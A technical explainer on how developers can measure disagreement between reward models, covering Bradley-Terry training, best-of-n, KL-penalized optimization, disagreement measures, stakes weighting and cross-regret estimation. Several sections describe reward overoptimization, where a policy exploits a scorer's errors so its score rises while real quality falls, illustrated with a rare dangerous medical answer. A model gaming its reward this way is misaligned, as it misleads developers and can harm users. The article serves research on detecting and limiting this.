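# Measuring how far two reward models disagree on decisions that matter

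## What reward models are and why equally good ones can differ

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use this number in place of human judgment because asking people to rate every answer a language model produces would be too slow and expensive. Reward models matter most for requests that have no single right answer, such as advice, summaries and essays. Developers can often use an automatic check instead to reward the language model in mathematics or programming.

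*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual recipe in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. A finite set of human preferences can't determine what score every possible response should get. Two reward models can therefore match those preferences equally often and still favour different answers to the next prompt, in which case the preferences don't determine which model a developer should pick.

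### From human choices to scores

To create preference data, an annotator reads a prompt with two or more responses and marks which response is better. The rationale is that people find this easier than writing a good answer themselves. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties, but Lambert notes that developers commonly keep only which response won before training. The winning response may still be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the alternatives shown.

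To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Although the contractors were screened and trained, two of them reading the same pair picked the same winner only about 73% of the time.

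Many teams now get some or all of their comparisons from AI systems, and the mix of human and AI labels behind the leading models is not public. Some reward models instead score a response against explicit criteria. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes the typical design, in which one component proposes criteria for the prompt and another checks the response against them. The standard reward model is still a scorer fitted to pairwise comparisons, and most research on disagreement is about this kind.

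To turn comparisons into scores, developers need a rule that links the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y2 to y1 is then

P(y2 preferred to y1) = sigmoid( r(x, y2) − r(x, y1) ),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

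The reward model starts as a pretrained language model (its starting model). Developers replace the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each comparison, the training loss is −log sigmoid( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ), which is close to zero when the winner scores much higher than the loser and grows steadily as the loser scores further above the winner.

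Only the difference between two scores enters that loss. Suppose someone adds a constant C(x) to every score, where C(x) may vary from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to a given prompt. Then

[ r(x, y2) + C(x) ] − [ r(x, y1) + C(x) ] = r(x, y2) − r(x, y1),

and every predicted probability stays where it was. The data cannot distinguish the shifted reward model from the original. This is a nuisance for anyone who wants to measure disagreement, because two reward models may sit five points apart on every response to a prompt and still rank those responses identically. It also spoils some ways of combining models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median or minimum of several scores means nothing if each reward model has its own C(x). They dealt with this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores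 in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### Two ways of using the scores

Best-of-n selection does not change the language model itself. For each prompt, the developer draws n responses from the policy (the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses) and keeps the one with the highest score. The constant C(x) has no effect here either, since it shifts all n scores equally. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores and moves the new policy, meaning the distribution of the kept responses, further from the original. This distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the original. A standard formula gives it as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

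Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left unchecked, it can drift far from ordinary text, so developers subtract a charge for moving away from the reference policy π₀, the policy before optimization. For each prompt, the goal is to find the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) under π − λ · KL(π, π₀).

The weight λ sets the price of moving. A small λ makes movement cheap and the optimization strong.

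This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a popular training method:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. We call the policy on the right-hand side the tilted policy. The objective equals λ · log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence of π from the tilted policy. The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the tilted policy maximizes the objective. Adding C(x) to the scores multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels, so the optimal policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma.

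If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by 0.2, the tilted policy at λ = 1 gives the higher-scoring one 55% of their combined probability. At λ = 0.05, that share rises to 98%. So at low λ, a score gap that is only weak evidence of which answer a person would prefer almost completely decides which one the user sees.

The formula assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. *PoEM* (2026) cautions that real training may not reach the policy the formula describes, because models are finite and optimization is imperfect. The formula is still the clearest description of what a reward model pushes a language model towards.

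### When the score rises and quality does not

A policy optimized against an imperfect score tends to exploit its errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe how the reward model's score typically keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it improves for a time and then often gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimization.

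Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this with a method that later work has copied many times. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in every pair as the winner. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, and then optimized a policy against each proxy. Because the gold model's scores defined true quality in this setup, they could measure true quality at every stage.

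Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell, following d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, α captures the early gain, and β captures the later damage. They fitted the best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

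They attribute the fall to optimization moving the policy toward responses unlike any in the training comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the data has no examples to correct it once answers grow longer than those annotators saw. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, though they warn that this result may depend on training settings.

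The experiments are four years old and the proxies were tiny by current standards, but the set-up remains sound. Coste and colleagues repeated it with openly available models, flipping a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators, and also found that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They proved, in a simplified theoretical model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experiments matched the predicted dependence on data, both for best-of-n and for an idealized version of KL-penalized training. Because of the logarithm, each further step in how far one can safely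 optimize takes several times more data than the step before.

The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that their set-up, which uses a gold model in place of people, leaves out any gap between what annotators mark and what people want. The set-up also tracks average quality, so two proxies with the same rise and fall in that average could still rank different responses highest for a given prompt. Gao and colleagues guessed that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, and reported weak evidence for it. Even if they are right, equally robust models need not favor the same answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found reward models of similar accuracy that diverged once optimization had changed the responses.

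### Which reward models count as plausible

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same dataset with about the same error rate. He named the effect after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting but equally credible accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the collection of such models. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) gives a working definition in which the set contains every model whose error on test data is within a chosen tolerance ε of that of a satisfactory reference model.

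Models in the set can still disagree on individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) lists credit scoring, criminal sentencing and medical diagnosis among the fields where equally accurate models disagree about individuals. A bank may refuse an applicant a loan because it happened to deploy one of these models rather than another.

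Under this definition, reward models are plausible when the available evidence, usually accuracy on held-out human comparisons, does not separate them. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models that predicted the choices of annotators in the training group 72.4% of the time and those of annotators outside it 69.6% of the time. At that level of accuracy, equally accurate models can still disagree often. Two reward models that are each right on 70% of pairs might make the same mistakes and never disagree on those pairs, or make entirely different mistakes and disagree on 60% of them.

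The tolerance ε is a judgment call that depends on the application. Sampling error is a sensible minimum. On 1,000 held-out comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point lead is weak grounds for excluding the lower-scoring model. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) defines the set of equally good models so that they must perform similarly on every metric the developer cares about, not on overall accuracy alone. For example, a developer could require similar accuracy on medical questions as well as on the whole test set, which would exclude some models that had looked interchangeable.

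### Which disagreements are consequential

A loan model's prediction is more or less the decision, but a reward model's score affects people only through best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which removes much of the disagreement between reward models. Ganesh and colleagues argue more generally that a Rashomon set matters only where choosing a different member would change real-world outcomes.

This suggests that a disagreement between reward models is consequential if it changes the optimized policy's output and that change does real harm. Two reward models that differ only by a constant C(x) don't meet the first condition, while two that lead to different but equally good birthday poems meet only the first. If a user asks what to do about a missed dose of a drug, and one reward model favours "take two now" while the other favours "skip it and ask your pharmacist", the disagreement meets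 both conditions.

Whether the first condition holds depends on how hard the developer optimizes. Suppose two reward models score the same pair of responses 0.2 points apart, but in opposite orders. At λ = 1, one resulting policy picks the first response 55% of the time and the other picks it 45% of the time, a difference few users would notice. Under stronger optimization, at λ = 0.05, the two policies almost always pick different responses. The second condition is harder to check because it requires a standard for how bad a choice is, and there is no better reason to take that standard from one plausible reward model than from another.

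Calling disagreement between reward models "policy-relevant" can mean two things, which are easily confused. It can mean that the reward models disagree about responses the optimized policy (the language model after training) will actually produce, or that they disagree on high-stakes topics such as medicine, law or elections. Neither implies the other. For example, two reward models might often disagree about the tone of an optimized policy's small talk while agreeing on its medical advice. Both kinds of disagreement need examining, with separate evidence for each.

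## From different scores to different choices

The simplest way to compare two reward models is to have both score the same responses to the same prompts. This requires only arithmetic on the two lists of scores, without training a policy. Six such measures are in common use. They can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models, because some measure how far apart the scores are and others measure whether the models would pick different responses.

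### Putting scores on a common scale

One reward model's scores may run from −30 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1, so a raw difference between them means little. The usual first step is to subtract an offset from each model's scores and divide by a measure of their spread. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) estimates the offset and spread on data kept separate from training and testing.

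This step leaves the prompt constants C(x) in place. *DARC* (2026) removes them by standardizing within each prompt: it subtracts the model's mean score over the candidate responses and divides by their standard deviation. With only two candidates, this division turns any two unequal scores into −0.71 and 0.71, whether the raw gap was three points or a hundredth of a point, so a near-tie looks the same as a strong preference. Subtracting the prompt mean but dividing by a single measure of spread for the whole dataset avoids this problem.

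Even then, a one-point gap may be strong evidence of human preference in one model and weak evidence in another. Platt scaling deals with this by fitting the gaps to human choices. *WildReward* (2026) uses the formula

confidence = sigmoid( a · gap + b ),

fitting a and b on half of a labelled test set and checking the result on the other half. If b is zero, a gap of 0.5 in a model with a = 4 and a gap of 2 in a model with a = 1 both mean 88% confidence. This is the most meaningful common scale for comparing gaps, but it needs human labels, and a fit made on ordinary responses may not hold for the unusual ones that strong optimization produces.

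Replacing scores with ranks also removes their scale. Afrin and Shihab warn that ranks alone don't justify adding scores across models, since the gap between first and second place may be large for one model and trivial for another.

Whether to remove prompt constants depends on the decision. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the top-scoring 30% of responses from a pool that spans many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted from each score the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but the average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six of the main reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt means had contained information about which prompts had good answers. That information is irrelevant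 when a reward model only chooses among answers to one prompt, as in best-of-n.

### Six measures and one example

Suppose model A scores the two responses to one prompt 2 and 3, and the two responses to another prompt 10 and 11. Model B scores the same responses 3 and 2, then 11 and 10. Across all four responses the correlation is about 0.97, which most people would read as near-perfect agreement. But if we choose the higher-scoring response to each prompt, we choose the second both times using A's scores and the first both times using B's.

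| Measure | Does doubling one model's scores change it? | Do prompt constants change it? | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score variance | Yes | Yes | 0.25 for each response |
| Correlation across all responses | No | Yes | 0.97 |
| Rank correlation within a prompt | No | No | −1 |
| Share of pairs ordered differently | No | No | 100% |
| Share of prompts with a different winner | No | No | 100% |
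| Score gap when winners differ | Yes | No | 1 point in each model |

**Score variance** takes the scores that several models give one response and averages their squared distances from the mean. It is convenient because it needs only one response, but it therefore ignores how the models scored the alternatives, which a choice depends on. In the example the variance is 0.25 for every response, far below the 16.25 variance of either model's scores across the four responses. Score variance can also be large for reasons that don't affect any choice. Adding 5 to A's scores on the first prompt would raise the variances there to 4 and 9 without changing either model's pick. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected variance is the sum of two terms, one from differences in the models' prompt constants and one from errors that vary between responses. Only the second term can change a choice, and standardizing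 over the whole dataset doesn't reliably remove the first.

**Correlation across all responses** pools every prompt. Let s be the share of a model's score variance that lies between prompts, meaning in the prompt averages. The overall correlation is then

r = √(s_A · s_B) · r_between + √((1 − s_A)(1 − s_B)) · r_within,

where r_between is the correlation between the two models' prompt averages and r_within is the correlation that remains after subtracting those averages. In the example s is 64/65 for both models, r_between is 1 and r_within is −1, which gives 64/65 − 1/65, or 0.97.

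Real scorers are less extreme, but the problem is still large. On HelpSteer, a set of responses with human helpfulness ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 65% of the variance in each of eighteen publicly released scorers, compared with 26% in the human ratings. If half the variance lies between prompts in both models and their prompt averages match perfectly, a weak within-prompt correlation of 0.2 still produces an overall correlation of 0.6.

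The remedy predates its use with language models. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between reward functions in general. As *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) explains, EPIC first removes reward shaping (terms that cannot affect which behaviour is best) and then computes a correlation, which ignores shift and scale. The 2020 paper proves that this distance bounds how much an optimal policy for one reward function can lose under the other. According to the 2022 paper, a drawback of the first step is that it evaluates learned rewards on inputs unlike their training data, where they are inaccurate. For best-of-n, the equivalent step only subtracts each model's mean score for each prompt, which needs no unusual inputs.

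**Rank correlation within a prompt** compares how two models order the responses to one prompt, and is usually averaged over prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues computed it on five responses per prompt. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores and gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top. If two models rank sixteen responses identically except for one swap of neighbours, the rank correlation is 0.997 whether the swap involves the best two responses or the worst two. But only swapping the best two changes which response the user sees.

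**The share of pairs ordered differently** has the same problem, since either swap affects one pair out of 120. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines a formal version. It draws two responses from the reference policy and counts a full disagreement if the two scorers order them oppositely, and half a disagreement if only one scorer ties them. The paper uses this to compare a learned reward with the true one, but the formula works for any two reward models. Sriraman and Block prefer it to squared error because multiplying a model's scores by a constant changes the squared error without changing any selection. They also show that a small share of misordered pairs does not guarantee a small loss in expected reward. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that retraining a small reward model with the same configuration changed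 the order of 15% to 19% of pairs, so a figure in that range is weak evidence that two models differ by more than training noise.

**The share of prompts with a different best-of-n winner** is the most direct measure of decision disagreement. It counts how often two models rank different responses first among the same n, ignoring the rest of the ranking. The share is hard to interpret without n, because two models that ranked responses at random would pick different winners on 50% of prompts at n = 2 and on 94% at n = 16. Eisenstein and colleagues found that some pairs of reward models differ more than half the time at best-of-16, which is still well below the 94% expected by chance. The measure also counts a full disagreement when the two winners are nearly identical.

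**The score gap when winners differ** addresses that last problem. If A picks y_A and B picks y_B, A's gap is r_A(x, y_A) − r_A(x, y_B), and B's gap is r_B(x, y_B) − r_B(x, y_A). Constants added to all of a prompt's scores cancel, but scale does not, so the choice of common scale matters most for this measure. For best-of-n, A's gap is also the cross-regret on that prompt, which is the value lost, as scored by A, when B makes the choice.

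*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure to find where ten reward models disagree most. It rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then selects the response pairs on which two models' gaps differ most. When the two models prefer different responses, that difference equals the sum of their gaps. It can also be large when they prefer the same response, since gaps of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by 0.8. For every two reward models, a language model judged the ten response pairs with the largest differences. Its judgments matched the best reward model's preferences 91.6% of the time and the worst's 24.9%, and ranking the models this way gave a substantially different order from a standard benchmark. The rescaling may explain some of the change in order, because a single extreme score stretches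 a model's range and shrinks all its other gaps. The pairs selected for that model will then tend to be ones where the other model has a large gap.

### How much a good correlation can hide

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures how a judge's correlation with response quality differs from its success at choosing the best response. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, each with four responses from Llama models. Landesberg prompted the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, to score each response from 0 to 100, then compared its scores with reference quality labels that came with the data.

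The correlation across all responses was 0.47, but within prompts it was only 0.27. To see what that meant for best-of-4, Landesberg calculated recovery, which is the judge's improvement over a random pick divided by the improvement from always picking the best-labelled response. Recovery was 21.0%. The judge found the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. With those shares in the formula above, agreement about which response was better contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. Ties made this worse, because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and so tied the two responses in 67% of comparisons. Adding one deliberately bad response per prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge had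 become no better at separating the similar responses.

Asking the judge directly which of two responses was better seemed to help a great deal in a best-of-2 audit of 7,000 pairs, where ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But 500 of those pairs were easy ones with a plainly bad response, which inflates the recovery figures. The gain reversed in a stricter best-of-4 test in which the judge compared every pair of responses. Recovery dropped from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. These samples are small, but the drops are reason not to assume that pairwise judging fixes best-of-n.

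Landesberg also recalibrated five judges' scores with a function that never reverses the order of two scores. The overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed. A developer who tracked only the correlation would have seen a large improvement in a judge that was making essentially the same choices.

The study compares a judge with reference labels, whereas nobody knows which of two plausible reward models is closer to the truth. The lesson still applies, because the formula for r holds for any two lists of scores, whether or not one of them is correct. If anything, the problem is worse for reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, since their training loss does not constrain the average score for each prompt. The findings about ties apply less well, because reward models output finely graded scores and seldom give two different responses exactly the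 same one. Recovery does not apply directly, because it requires a trusted label. Landesberg measured selection with a fixed judge and extends the argument to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

The judges in the study are more than a year old, but newer models have the same variance structure. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 60% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores and 55% in Claude Haiku 5.5's.

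### Weighting choices by stakes

All six measures count a disagreement about a birthday poem as heavily as one about a drug dose. A developer can correct this by giving each prompt x a weight w(x) for how much a bad choice would matter. If d(x) is 1 when the winners differ and 0 otherwise, the weighted disagreement is

Σ w(x) · d(x) / Σ w(x).

Suppose a test set has 90 casual prompts with weight 1 and 10 medical prompts with weight 9. One pair of reward models picks different winners on 40 casual prompts and 1 medical prompt, and a second pair does so on 5 casual prompts and 8 medical ones. The first pair disagrees on 41% of the prompts and the second on 13%. When the prompts are weighted, the disagreements make up 27% of the total weight for the first pair and 43% for the second.

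The easiest way to set weights is to sort topics into tiers. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) did this in *HALF*, a test of bias in language models. They gave medicine, law, recruitment and mental health a weight of 3; education, recommendation and translation a 2; and news summaries and general chat a 1. They acknowledge that the tiers are subjective and that medical translation, for instance, would belong in the top tier. They also report that weighting moved GPT-4.1 from second place to fourth, but their unweighted scores for all eight models match the scores on just one of the twelve datasets, a test of social stereotypes. When all twelve are averaged, GPT-4.1 ranks fifth with or without the weights.

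*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, compared three sets of weights: all equal; 1, 2 and 4; and 1, 3 and 9. The ranking of methods hardly changed, but under the steepest weights the amount of work a system could take on within a fixed error rate roughly halved on one dataset and rose slightly on another. A developer asking which pair of reward models disagrees more may therefore get the same answer from several reasonable weightings, but one who sets a limit on acceptable disagreement should report the figure under each.

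Tiers give every medical question the same weight. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how serious a failure would be on each of 15,000 prompts. From four prompts at a time, language models picked the ones where a failure would have the greatest and the least consequences, and a Bradley-Terry model turned those picks into a continuous scale. Twenty-five human annotators did the same task on 1,500 of the prompts, and their ranking correlated with the language models' ranking at 0.71. That is good enough to find the prompts that deserve attention, but it is weaker support for the exact weights, because judgments about which failure is worse give little information about how many times worse it is.

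The measure also has to combine severity with frequency, since the share of medical questions in a test set may be far higher or lower than in real use. Usage data can supply the real proportions. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts 250,000 conversations by the stakes of the task, from casual chat to work whose effects are hard to undo.

All these weights are assigned to the prompt, but two reward models can disagree harmlessly on a high-stakes prompt. For example, they may choose different answers to a question about a missed dose when both answers give the same correct advice and one is merely friendlier. A developer could better estimate the harm from a disagreement by showing annotators the two winning responses and asking how much harm choosing the wrong one would cause. This takes more work than labelling prompts, but it is needed only for prompts on which the winners differ.

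## The value lost by optimizing for the wrong model

In best-of-n the user sees one response, so cross-regret on a prompt is just the score gap between two winners. Reinforcement learning shifts the probability of every response, so the definition has to compare whole policies. Take two reward models, r₁ and r₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the tilted policies that optimize them, starting from the same reference policy π₀ with the same λ. Then

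r₂'s regret = (average of r₂ under π₂) − (average of r₂ under π₁).

r₂'s regret is the value, measured by r₂, that a developer loses by optimizing for r₁ instead of r₂. Swapping the two models gives r₁'s regret. A developer can compute both without knowing which model is closer to the truth. If r₂ were exactly right, its regret would be the value actually lost by choosing r₁.

### One rare response

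Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with a (probability 0.50), b (probability 0.49) or c (probability 0.01). Model r₁ scores these responses 0, 1 and 4, and r₂ scores them 0, 1 and −4. If the prompt is a medical question, c might be a detailed answer that r₁ rewards for thoroughness and r₂ penalizes for recommending a dangerous dose.

If we draw pairs of different responses from the reference policy, 96% of them consist of a and b, which both models order the same way. A test set of ordinary responses would therefore show near-perfect agreement. The regrets depend heavily on λ:

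| λ | Probability of c after optimizing r₁ | r₂'s regret | r₁'s regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 4.29 | 2.74 |

At λ = 4 it hardly matters which model the developer picks. At λ = 0.5, optimizing r₁ turns a one-in-a-hundred response into the usual one, a loss of more than four points as measured by r₂. The share of misordered pairs is 4% at every λ.

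The two regrets differ because the gap between b and c is larger under r₂ than under r₁. With very strong optimization, π₁ almost always gives c and π₂ almost always gives b. Moving from b to c lowers r₂ by five points (from 1 to −4), while moving from c to b lowers r₁ by three (from 4 to 1). A developer who computes only one of the regrets could therefore underestimate the potential loss.

A difference in scale also makes the regrets unequal, and can make one of them negative. Suppose r₂ scores two equally likely responses 0 and 1, and r₁ scores them 0 and 2. At λ = 1, π₂ gives the better response 73% of the time and π₁ gives it 88% of the time, so r₂'s regret is −0.15. This happens because π₂ maximizes the average of r₂ minus the KL penalty, and π₁ gets a higher average r₂ only by moving further from the reference policy. If we subtract each policy's KL penalty from its average r₂ before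 comparing the two policies, r₂'s regret becomes λ · KL(π₁, π₂), which is never negative.

Even without the penalties, the two regrets can't both be negative. Taking logarithms of the tilted-policy formula shows that r₁ − r₂ equals λ · log(π₁/π₂) plus a constant for each prompt. Averaging this under π₁, and subtracting its average under π₂, gives

r₁'s regret + r₂'s regret = λ · [ KL(π₁, π₂) + KL(π₂, π₁) ].

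The sum of the two regrets is zero only if the two policies are identical. It summarizes in one number how far apart the two reward models push a policy, but it hides which model's regret is larger. It also depends on the scale of the rewards, so both models should be on a common scale before their regrets are compared.

### Estimating regret without training a policy

The definition seems to require two trained policies. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that samples from the reference policy are enough. Their result concerns any two reward models: r, which the developer optimizes, and r′, which measures the outcome. Write E for an average under the reference policy and define the tilt of a response as

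t(y) = exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / E[ exp( r(x, y)/λ ) ].

The tilted policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by t(y), so the average of r′ under the tilted policy is E[ t · r′ ]. The average of t is 1, because the new probabilities must add up to one. The change in r′ is therefore

E[ t · r′ ] − E[ r′ ] = E[ t · r′ ] − E[ t ] · E[ r′ ] = Cov( r′, t ),

which is the covariance of r′ with the tilt. Optimizing r raises r′ if the responses that r favours tend to score well on r′, and lowers it if they tend to score badly.

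In the three-response example at λ = 1, r₁'s tilts are 0.42 for a, 1.14 for b and 22.96 for c. Their covariance with r₂ is −0.81, so optimizing r₁ lowers the average of r₂ by 0.81 from its starting value of 0.45. Optimizing r₂ instead raises that average by 0.28. r₂'s regret is the difference between the two changes, 1.08.

To estimate regret in practice, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Draw n responses to each prompt from the reference policy.
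2. Score every response with both reward models, on a common scale.
3. Give response i the weight v_i = exp( r₁(y_i)/λ ) / Σ_j exp( r₁(y_j)/λ ), and compute a second set of weights u_i in the same way from r₂.
4. Estimate r₂'s regret on the prompt as Σ_i (u_i − v_i) · r₂(y_i), and r₁'s regret as Σ_i (v_i − u_i) · r₁(y_i).
5. Average over prompts, weighting them by stakes if the stakes differ.

Prompt constants cancel in steps 3 and 4, so there is no need to remove them. The same scores work for every value of λ, so plotting regret against λ takes little extra compute. The plot shows where regret starts to climb, which a developer needs to know when deciding how hard to optimize.

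Anyone implementing this from the paper should follow its Theorem 2. Definition 1, which gives the estimator, appears to swap r and r′ in one term, which puts the model being measured in the exponent. The proof in the appendix has them in the right places. The error has no effect when r and r′ are the same model, but it makes the cross-regrets wrong.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the estimator on summarization with a language model of 1 billion parameters and on safety with one of 7 billion. Its estimates usually stabilized with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. However, they estimated only how much a reward model's own score would rise. Estimating cross-regret can take more samples, because the responses that one reward model scores highly may be those on which the other's scores vary most.

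The experiments also compared predicted gains with real ones. Best-of-n came close to the predicted maximum at every distance from the reference policy, for n up to 10,000. Two common reinforcement learning methods (PPO and GRPO) and direct preference optimization fell well short of it. A cross-regret estimate therefore describes an ideal optimizer more than an actual training run. The experiments didn't check whether a policy that gains less than predicted on r₁ also loses less than predicted on r₂.

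Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply the same identity to a learned reward model and the true one, which gives cross-regret with the true model in place of r₂. The formula contains exp( (r₁ − r₂)/λ ), and they conclude that the loss grows exponentially as λ falls. This can hold only over a limited range of λ, because the loss can't exceed the difference between r₂'s best and worst scores. In the three-response example, r₂'s regret rises about twelvefold as λ falls from 4 to 1 but only fourfold as λ falls from 1 to 0.5, and it can never exceed 5.

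### Why the estimate fails under strong optimization

The procedure can only reweight responses that are in the sample. A sample of 100 responses from the three-response example has a 37% chance of missing c. If it does, only a and b remain, and the two models agree completely on those, so the estimated regret is zero at every λ even though the true value at λ = 0.5 is 4.29. Nothing in the sample would reveal the error, and a confidence interval computed by resampling the same 100 responses would run from zero to zero.

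A real language model can always produce responses rarer than those in the sample, and these have more influence as λ shrinks. Reweighting n sampled responses can't represent a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is more than log n, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 responses and 9.2 for 10,000. As λ shrinks, nearly all the weight moves to the highest-scoring sampled response. The estimate then stops changing with λ and equals the score gap between two best-of-n responses.

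The effective sample size, 1 / Σ v_i², is roughly the number of equally weighted responses the estimate rests on. For 1,000 draws from the example with r₁'s weights, it is about 970 at λ = 4, 170 at λ = 1 and 13 at λ = 0.5. A low value means the estimate is unreliable, but a high value is weaker evidence that it is reliable, because the calculation leaves out any rare response that was never drawn.

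Monteiro Paes and colleagues list slow convergence at small λ among their paper's limitations. They also derive a formula for the estimator's variance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a limited sample, however, the formula can miss the same problem that the effective sample size misses. Drawing more responses helps only up to a point, since covering a KL divergence of 20 would take about 500 million per prompt. For strong optimization, the more dependable check is to train a policy on each reward model and score its responses with the other. That takes a lot of compute, and it mixes the effects of the reward model with those of the training run.

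### Distances between reward functions

A single distance between two reward models, independent of λ, would be convenient. Such distances exist for agents that move through an environment, where a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step from state s to state s′ by action a. The earliest is EPIC (*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*), which removes shaping from both reward functions and then computes the correlation between them.

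Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, so the best behaviour stays the same. To remove them, EPIC replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where the capital letters S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. The first two terms in the brackets cancel Φ(s′) and Φ(s), and the last removes any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two converted functions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

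If π_A and π_B are the best policies for R_A and R_B, the paper's bound on regret is

regret under R_A from using π_B ≤ 16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖ measures the overall size of the rewards. K is large enough that neither policy takes any step more than K times as often as that step occurs in the data used to compute the distance. If the data rarely include a step that an optimized policy takes constantly, K must be huge and the bound guarantees very little.

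The paper illustrates the danger with Mirage, a reward function for a simulated maze. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. On data from an expert that goes straight to the goal, the EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 for Mirage and 0.1 for a reward function learned from preferences, so the learned one looked far worse. But an agent trained on the learned reward had a return of −5.6, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward, while an agent trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4. On data that mixed expert and random behaviour, Mirage's distance from the true reward rose to 0.40. The out-of-the-way spot corresponds to response c.

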